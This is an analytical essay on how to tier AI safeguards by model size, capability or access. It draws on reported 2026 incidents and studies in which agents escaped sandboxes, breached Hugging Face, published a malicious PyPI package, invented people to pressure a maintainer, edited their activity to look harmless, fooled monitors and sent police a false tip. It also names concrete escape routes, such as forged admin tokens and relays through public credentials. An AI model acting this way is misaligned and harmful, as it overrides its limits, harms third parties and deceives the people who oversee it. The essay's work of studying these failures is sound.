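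A rule covering every hacking task avoids that problem, because staff know the task before they start. It would have covered both models in July, but not the first notes in May, which came from agents trying to complete a spreadsheet and find a protein database file. Those agents weren't supposed to hack anything, but they had tools, a shared service and a task they couldn't finish. Only a rule based on tools covers every column of the table, but it also covers a lot of harmless work.

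OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning, covered many frontier reinforcement learning runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the July evaluations. OpenAI had given priority to work that combined advanced models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The evaluations were not covered even though they had a similar combination of advanced models and tools.

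The gap therefore came from how OpenAI classified the work, and changing the size threshold would not have closed it unless the threshold also applied to evaluations. OpenAI's August monitoring rule covers evaluations with tools. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

That is plausible, because the agents regained internet access on July 8 and first accessed Hugging Face's production secrets about three days later, on July 11. But the claim comes from OpenAI's own analysis after the event. OpenAI also used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors for reviewing old records, and it doesn't say how much those lessons improved the current system. A monitor is likely to do better on an attack its designers have already studied than on a new one.

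An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded to it correctly. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. When other responders investigated the outage on July 5, the leaders in charge didn't know how significant the board was, and they allowed the hacking evaluations to resume two days later.

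## Do larger models misbehave more?

A model's propensity to misbehave is separate from its ability, so larger models don't necessarily misbehave more just because they can generally do more. Testers can easily confuse the two. Suppose a small model and a large one each try to attack an outside company in 40 per cent of runs. The small model succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, and the large one in nine-tenths. A tester who counts completed attacks will record 8 per cent for the small model and 36 per cent for the large one, although both were equally inclined to attack.

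The Hugging Face incident can't be used to separate the two, because the research model and Sol may have differed in ability and token budget. Since then, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have tested several models in the same scenarios. The best evidence from these tests comes from comparing versions of one model that were trained differently. Comparisons between models of different sizes are weaker evidence, mainly because the leading developers keep their parameter counts secret.

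### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three July cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, and a fourth from January that Anthropic found later. The same outside partner built all the tests, and each prompt wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

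Mythos 5 was responsible for the worst case. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's database. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran the model from points in the record with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

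An unreleased research model, which Anthropic considers roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capability, behaved somewhat better. It spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica, and broke into a third party's system. It stopped once it recognised the mistake, but that may have been luck, because it stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of replays from the same point.

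The two Opus models went wrong in other ways. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It acted against the company's site in about 69 per cent of replays. A record showing the business was years old barely changed that rate, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut it to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task after breaking its own target, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it eventually broke into someone else's machine.

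These cases can't show whether misbehavior rises or falls with model size. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe, but it hasn't published how many runs of each model combined an open connection with a task the model couldn't finish. Without those counts, nobody can calculate incident rates for each model.

### The simulated replication

To measure how often models misbehave, Anthropic built simulations of the incidents, in which a language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the outside world. In the main test, the model got a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system, and it reports rates across 150 runs. A second test used ordinary software, data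 and operations tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempted sandbox escape in ordinary coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

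The model names give a rough idea of size, since Sonnet is a cheaper line than Opus and Mythos is a class above Opus. If that order is right, misbehavior in the table doesn't rise steadily with size. Mythos 5 behaved worst in the hacking task by a wide margin, but its successor in the same class, Mythos 5.1, behaved about as well as Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was also the most capable of the eight models, and it never tried to leave its sandbox.

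The Sonnet and Opus pairs gave mixed results. On the hacking task, Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.6, while Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5. Assuming 150 runs per model, chance could easily produce the six-point gap between the 4.6 models, but not the 19-point gap between the two newer ones, which is the best evidence in the table that a smaller model can be better behaved than a larger one of the same generation. On sandbox escape, Sonnet did worse than Opus in both pairs. Anthropic's caption calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt an escape, but its chart puts Sonnet 4.6 eleven points higher.

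Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order. The auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour, which probably inflates the rates, and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in real use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated, so it's hard to know how many of these runs would have gone the same way on the real internet.

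The ranking also changes with the situation. When Anthropic replayed single decisions from the incident records, Opus 5 always declined to proceed at the one taken from Mythos 5's record. It almost never declined at the one from the research model's record, where Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both declined about 85 per cent of the time. A company that tested only one of these records would have misjudged how Opus 5 behaves in the other.

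### The same model with different training

The cleanest comparisons hold the parameter count fixed and change the training. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments, described earlier, changed a model's weights but not its size. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, while the trained model, Hacker-Opus, attacked third-party systems even after describing them as real.

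Anthropic tested a similarly trained Opus 4.8 variant on a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. It made the exploits easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The variant attacked in 38 per cent of runs (error range roughly 26 to 52 per cent), while all eight models in the table above, including Mythos 5, scored zero. A company that put its largest models in a strict tier and its Opus-class models in a lighter one would have wrongly placed this dangerous variant in the lighter tier.

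The experiment is an extreme case because Anthropic knew that every environment in the mix was hackable. Qi and colleagues still think it is a plausible proxy for a real run at a company that hadn't put much effort into finding hackable environments. They also found that Hacker-Opus seemed aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and they saw no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage.

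Training can also reduce misbehavior. Anthropic built a few environments with impossible tasks, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. Staff found the version trained without them more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that version. Anthropic now calls leaving the environments out a mistake.

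In a follow-up, Anthropic compared two branches trained from the same checkpoint, taken midway through reinforcement learning. It scored the checkpoint and both branches from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) for biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the branch that became Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the branch trained with a wider set of alignment environments averaged 2.8.

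Misbehaviour also does not always increase during training. Opus 5's average on the same scale fell from about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end, while OpenAI's research model increasingly probed its environment as training continued. Both runs added training compute, so a rule that tightened safeguards as compute accumulated would have matched the trend in OpenAI's model but not in Opus 5.

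OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior, and the company paused internal access until it had added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions.

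Persistence makes capability and propensity harder to separate, because a model that makes a hundred attempts will find weaknesses that an equally skilled but less persistent model misses. Some of the misbehavior also came from forgetting instructions, which OpenAI found its models did more in long sessions. Training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't give the size of this model or the earlier ones, so size may have contributed, but the remedies it describes didn't involve changing model size.

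### The UK institute's incident and its replays

The UK AISI incident provides rates of misbehaviour for several models on the same task, which Anthropic's incidents couldn't. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July 2026. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

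Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the tenth, out of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models had none in 44. The runs weren't independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Faulty prompts also gave some agents the false impression that no permitted solution existed.

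Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They started from the summary the agent relied on to continue its work, and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added evidence, giving it up to 50 turns per run to continue.

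With all 16 facts in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When asked directly, it usually answered after about four facts that attacking would hurt a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in three of 25 runs with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they had called the attack harmful when asked. Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the study, never attacked.

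The researchers then tested eight models on 100 varied simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
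| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models with attack rates of zero show why propensity needs to be considered separately from capability. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because its reasoning had ruled the attack out, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. With an easier route or a little more skill, GPT-5.5 might have had a higher rate even if its propensity were the same.

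Misbehaviour rose with capability most clearly among OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for Sol and 32 per cent for Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think greater ability may partly explain both this rise and the jump from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Astra's figure is the hardest to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that the tool results were fabricated. Among Claude models, misbehaviour fell after Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5.1 is more capable.

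That reversal may be less reassuring than it looks. Mythos 5's outputs mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, whereas those of the newer Claude models did so far more often. The newer models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the test, and the researchers say they can't tell how much of the fall in misbehaviour came from better alignment.

Mythos 5.1 also scored 33 per cent on Anthropic's replication and 0.3 per cent here. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Anthropic counted more kinds of act and gave the model no permitted solution. But a developer that wanted to set tiers by a model's "misbehaviour rate" would have to choose between rates that differ about a hundredfold. The finding that Mythos 5 did worst of the models tested in both is more robust.

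### Comparisons across sizes

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested 12 models from six developers, 20 times each, in a fictional scenario at an AI company. In the scenario, a manager has overruled the model's ethical objection to an experiment, and the model has enough access to interfere. The researchers counted secret sabotage separately from interference that the model admitted to the team.

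Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's lighter line, interfered in eight, none secretly. Size may not explain this gap, because Flash was also a newer generation and the researchers had refined the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which share a generation, interfered in 11 and 13 runs. Opus 4.7 interfered in only two, so the change between successive Opus versions was much larger than the difference between Sonnet and Opus.

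Twenty runs are too few to rank models, as Lynch and colleagues warn. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 74 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and from about 43 to 82 per cent for Opus 4.6, so a real difference of 20 points could easily go undetected.

Much smaller models can acquire bad tendencies too. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, Turner and colleagues reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, more than 5,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. A model that small could do little harm through hacking, but the result suggests that no model is too small for training to go wrong in this way.

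A link between model size and misbehavior is most plausible for reward hacking. A more capable model finds more loopholes in its training tasks, gets rewarded for using them, and so has more chances to learn that cheating works. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported something similar in 2022, in simulated tasks such as traffic control. Agents with larger networks often scored higher on a flawed reward while doing worse at the intended goal, though those networks were tiny by current standards. Qi and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as models get smarter, which would give developers a reason to examine the training of their largest models most closely.

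That link depends on the environments having loopholes. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in their rates of sandbox escape, and it attributes the lower rates of its newer models to the removal of exploitable environments, but it has not confirmed either point. If it is right, a larger model trained on sound tasks may be safer than a smaller one trained on carelessly designed ones. Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 could be an example.

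### Why a low rate can still be a high risk

A defender of scale could accept all of this but argue that larger models need stricter safeguards because each act of misbehaviour does more damage. The arithmetic partly supports this. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8 per cent of the UK institute's runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in one run out of 300. If an attack by Mythos 5.1 did 24 times as much harm on average as one by Opus 4.8, the expected harm per run would be equal. A ratio of that order could be realistic for attacks on well-defended systems, since the weaker model might achieve nothing.

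A low measured rate can also still mean many incidents. Opus 5.5 attacked in none of 300 runs. If those runs were independent, the result would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 1 per cent. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar evaluations could see about 100 attacks. The real uncertainty is greater, because the runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each.

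A capable model may also be harder to catch. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the incident records, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. It also flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during that model's attack, with Opus 4.7's reasoning left in.

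Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents, although Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In the UK incident, however, after someone challenged it in public, the same model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Qi and colleagues found it very difficult to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus, which was an Opus-class model, not one of Anthropic's largest.

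The reply therefore supports stricter treatment of models that can do more damage or evade monitoring, regardless of their measured rate of misbehavior. It supports using scale only to the extent that scale identifies those models. Mythos 5 and Anthropic's research model were roughly equal in capability, yet the monitor flagged only the research model, apparently because that model had noticed the harm it was causing and written it down.

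## How much of the risk comes from tools, access and environment?

Testing several models in one scenario shows how much of the risk depends on the model, but measuring the effect of tools, access and environment requires keeping the model the same and changing its surroundings. OpenAI ran such a test after the Hugging Face incident. The reported effect is roughly as large as the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the UK institute's hacking challenges.

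### The same model with production instructions

OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In the baseline condition, the model got the short, generic system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session) that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. In the production condition, it got the system prompt and harness of a public product. The harness is the software that passes instructions to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. According to OpenAI's technical report, the production condition could cut the rate of compromise to less than 1 per cent of the baseline.

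OpenAI attributes the fall to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. There may have been two experiments, or OpenAI may have described one inconsistently. Codex would be the closer comparison with July, because a coding agent works with files and a command line, much as the ExploitGym agents did.

OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary. It hasn't published which models it tested, how many runs it did, or how often the model misbehaved in the baseline condition. If the baseline rate were 50 per cent, OpenAI would need about 600 production runs without a compromise to be 95 per cent confident of a hundredfold fall, to below 0.5 per cent. With a baseline of 5 per cent, it would need about 6,000. OpenAI also writes that the rate "can drop" this far, which sounds more like its best result than its average.

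The test changed the prompt and the harness together. The prompt is more likely to have caused the drop, since Codex's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and prevent harmful actions, but the harness may also have restricted the model's tools. OpenAI also doesn't report how many tasks the model solved in each condition. If the production settings made the model give up sooner, some of the drop came from it doing less.

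Other tests also suggest that instructions matter a lot, but their effect varies between models. In replays of the hacking incidents, an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely, while a "DO NOT ATTACK" section cut Mythos 5's attack rate only about eightfold. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will respond to a prompt as well as the last one did.

OpenAI's products have further protections that the July evaluations lacked. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, and in Codex's "auto-review" mode a second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions. When OpenAI ran auto-review on records from the incident, the second model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This test doesn't show how the agents would have responded to being stopped, and agents that persistent might have tried something else.

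The Frontier Model Forum describes a trade-off in which better-aligned models might need fewer access restrictions. The result of the production test complicates this, because a model that seems well aligned when it has product instructions may behave much worse in a research cluster without those instructions.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the police form

Live internet access was the main problem in a set of cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic places in its "small, fast model class" in the model's *System Card* (2025).

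On July 18, Haiku was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and performing them. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a tip form run by the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message Haiku submitted, in which it claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

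The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for the delay. Part of the reason may be that Haiku's task had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic began reviewing its records in July, but it looked at hacking evaluations first and only later included other runs with internet access.

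Filling in a text box takes almost no capability, so nearly any model that can use a browser could have sent the tip. A size threshold would have had to be extremely low to include Haiku. Without a live connection, the false statement would have stayed on Anthropic's machines, and the test would probably have worked just as well with a saved copy of the page.

The other cases needed more skill. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a university's server, and queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Claude also reused access tokens to reach restricted data, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching webpages. Fortune reports that in another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped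 before the last step.

The cases that Anthropic described in detail arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection, according to a Korean developer forum's summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). A rule that isolated only hacking tests would not have covered them. Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence: Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given.

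These cases can't be used to calculate rates by model because, as Rijo notes, Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of records it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Haiku's tip shows that a small model can do this, but not whether small models do it more or less often than large ones.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, for every model, until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". When the company tried new tools on the cases in the disclosure, they blocked every one, though the examples were already known. The suspension limits testing, because Anthropic had deliberately connected some evaluations to the internet to grade Claude on real-world tasks. The company also thinks that clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some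 of the cases. But users give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it doesn't want to depend on careful instructions alone.

These cases had minimal real-world impact, and Anthropic considers them much less severe than its four hacking incidents, in which misconfigured internet access let models break into other organisations' systems. An open connection made both sets of cases possible, but the models' skill and the nature of the task affected how much damage followed. The UK institute's July tests also suggest that the model matters, since all seven models had the same open connection but Mythos 5 was responsible for nearly all the unsanctioned action. Deliberately enabling internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests then, but Anthropic reports that it no longer is.

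### What each affordance adds

The idea of treating access as a separate source of risk is older than these incidents. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues developed it in Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). They use a system's affordances to distinguish three kinds of capability:

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute capability | Anything the system could do, given any affordances | A model knows how to browse the web but has no connection |
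| Contextual capability | What it can do now, with the affordances it has | The same model browses once someone connects it |
| Reachable capability | What it can do now, plus what it could do with affordances it can obtain for itself | A model that is bad at arithmetic finds a calculator website |

Sharkey and colleagues regard absolute capability and affordances as independent, and want closer auditing as either increases. They also recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances. In their view, the distinction between training and deployment matters only because it roughly tracks how much access a system has. That view has held up well, since both the Hugging Face attack and the Philadelphia tip came from tests.

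A model without network access can still damage its developer's systems, but one with access can harm anybody it can reach online. Read-only access is also harder to guarantee than it sounds. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents sent data out through a service meant to give them controlled access to web content. They found already public access tokens belonging to six Hugging Face users, used them to create a repository, and set up a small program there to relay their traffic. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and allows them only a cached service when a task needs it.

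A model with credentials can act with someone else's authority, often without any hacking. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the software package service, which was all they needed to build the May message board. A shared login also makes it harder to tell which workload did what. OpenAI stopped issuing it to new workloads after the outage in early July. That month, one agent also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

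Haiku needed only a web form, but a model that can execute code can build tools and use them at machine speed. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents wrote a script that collected new commands every five seconds. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

The governance framework *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) classifies code execution as a capability and uses "affordance" only for a system's components and design. Its advice to assess what an agent can do, instead of listing its tools, matters more than this difference in wording. For example, a single connection to GitHub, the code-hosting site, can let an agent both read proposed changes and commit its own code. Two workloads listed as having "GitHub access" may therefore carry very different risks.

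A longer time limit gives a model more attempts, which is why it raised Sol's ExploitGym score. But limiting each run doesn't limit a group of agents if one can leave its work for the next. In July, message boards and stored files outlasted the agents that made them, and the Astra-family model used such remnants to regain administrator access. A developer that sets a time limit should also clear anything a run could have written to shared storage.

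The number of copies can cancel out even a very large improvement in behaviour. If each of N independent runs has a probability p of a serious breach, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose production settings cut p from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

| Number of runs | Chance of a breach at 1% per run | Chance of a breach at 0.01% per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
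| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

If each run becomes a hundred times less likely to cause a breach but there are a hundred times as many runs, the overall chance of a breach is about the same as before. Agents that can communicate aren't independent, and they can make a breach much worse, because one that gets out can tell the others how to do it.

Switching off safeguards removes something that might have stopped a model from using the tools it already has. A hacking evaluation has to run without classifiers that block exploits, but a check on whether the model is staying inside the test can remain on, because it doesn't interfere with the skill being measured. Anthropic has built a classifier for this, which looks for a model that is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and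 alerts a person.

### When a model widens its own access

Ignoring the model and tiering work entirely by what the developer gives it is unreliable, because a model's actual access may exceed what the developer intended. The July agents were not supposed to have direct internet access, but they got around that restriction by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service.

Models can also do this while training on mundane tasks. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a specific "updated" time on a locally hosted social media site, whose interface had no way to set the time. While exploring, the agent found that its browser was running with root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. It gave itself administrator rights by rewriting the file that controls them, then changed the time. The scoring system rewarded it for finishing the task. A form listing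 this workload's affordances would have included a browser but not control of the machine.

Similarly, agents can turn limited credentials into broader ones. In June, agents sent the package service a legitimate token along with a forged administrator token that had an invalid signature. A flaw caused the service to return a validly signed token with administrator rights. OpenAI had given the agents an ordinary login, but a model capable of finding the flaw could use that login to take control of the service.

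A tier should therefore reflect what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capability, which depends partly on how strong the model is. Picking up an exposed password takes little skill, adapting a published exploit takes more, and finding a new flaw in well-tested software takes a great deal. Anthropic's experience suggests that the easy routes are common. In evaluations of pre-release models inside its own sandbox tooling, it found configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems beyond the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources.

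How much the model's strength matters depends on how well the developer has built the environment. Suppose 2 per cent of sandboxes have a mistake that any model would find and use. In a sound sandbox, a weak model escapes 0.1 per cent of the time and a strong one 5 per cent. The overall chance of escape is

weak model: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

strong model: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 6.9%

The strong model is about three times as likely to get out. If the developer then reduces configuration mistakes to 0.1 per cent of sandboxes, the chance of getting out falls to 0.2 per cent for the weaker model and 5.1 per cent for the strong one, which makes the strong model about 25 times as likely to get out. Better engineering makes both models safer, but most of the remaining risk comes from the strong one. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever all models can exploit mistakes equally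 easily and stronger models are better at getting past sound defences. A company with badly configured test environments should worry about all its models, but has more reason to concentrate on its strongest once it has fixed them.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for concentrating on access. They recommend managing a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, because researchers still understand too little about which capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control. Permissions determine how a system may use an affordance. An agent with access to a database, for example, might be permitted only to read it. For each affordance, a developer should ask whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible, then grant the minimum.

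This is sensible advice, and a developer can follow it before it has any test results. It would have helped with Haiku, whose test didn't obviously need permission to submit anything. But Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems could acquire affordances and permissions independently, or manipulate people into granting them. Mythos 5 made a crude attempt at such manipulation when it invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting its code. A developer needs some idea of a model's capability to judge how likely it is to succeed at either.

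Isolation strong enough for any model, which supporters of tiering by access alone could propose, may be feasible for a short test on a disconnected machine. But most training and internal use need software packages, shared storage or company data, and each connection is a possible way out. OpenAI now designs its research clusters on the assumption that a model may find unknown flaws and take over a whole machine or service, and it is developing tools that use its own models to attack those clusters regularly. Since a sandbox that has contained this year's models hasn't been tested on next year's, a closed network is a weaker safeguard when the model inside is stronger than any that has tried to break it.

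## Can capability evaluations set the tiers instead?

How strong a sandbox needs to be depends on how good the model inside it is at hacking, and the most direct way to find that out is to test the model. Training compute is only a stand-in for the test result. But test results come late and depend a lot on how testers run the evaluation, so a rule based on capability can also put a model in the wrong tier.

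### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before stricter protection applies. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, for example, if it can either exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened systems without human help or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. No single test measures either ability, and the definition gives no number for "many".

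The Preparedness Framework therefore relies on indirect evidence. As OpenAI describes the process, staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as an attack exercise supervised by experts. The company's leadership makes the final decision. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings, but OpenAI still regards any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

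On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It based this judgment on both recent tests and expert assessments. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence. Experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, with web access and up to 64 subagents (helper copies), without suggesting any ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

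The security firm Irregular reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader of the definition could argue that OpenAI hadn't shown success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, which makes sense if scores are lower bounds on capability. But two careful companies could classify the same model differently, which is much less likely when they count FLOP.

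### Results that come too late

Developers can't test a model before it exists. On July 19, nineteen days before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, a model from the same family took administrator access to the company's package service. The formal finding that Astra was Critical came 25 days after the announcement. If OpenAI had waited for it before tightening its controls, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker ones.

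A capability evaluation can itself be the most dangerous workload, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If strict safeguards apply only after a model has shown dangerous ability, the evaluation that reveals that ability runs under lighter ones.

A developer can avoid this by applying the strictest protection to every hacking test, regardless of the model, as OpenAI has done since August. OpenAI also ran Astra on a newer version of ExploitGym that stays offline and prevents the model from installing software packages during a run. This closes the route the July agents used, but not every test can be restricted this way. For example, Astra's browser and operating-system tests included web access.

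### How many tokens should a test allow?

Hacking scores rise with inference compute, so a model can score below a threshold at one token budget and above it at another. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown asking, "at what inference budget should safety evaluations be run?"

Until recently the size of the token budget in a test hardly mattered, because most models stopped improving early in a long run. UK AISI and Irregular found that this had changed for hacking since about November 2025. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, and with the extra tokens they solved some tasks that no model had solved before. UK AISI later studied software engineering, mathematics and healthcare as well as hacking, and found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically understate what models can do.

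Suppose a model scores 50 on a test with a budget of 1 million tokens, the threshold is 60, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 8 points. A researcher then gives the model a workload with 50 million tokens:

50 + 8 × log₁₀(50) ≈ 63.6

The model scored below the safety threshold in the test but exceeds it in deployment. Real curves flatten or jump, so a developer can't safely rely on a calculation like this far beyond the budgets it has tested.

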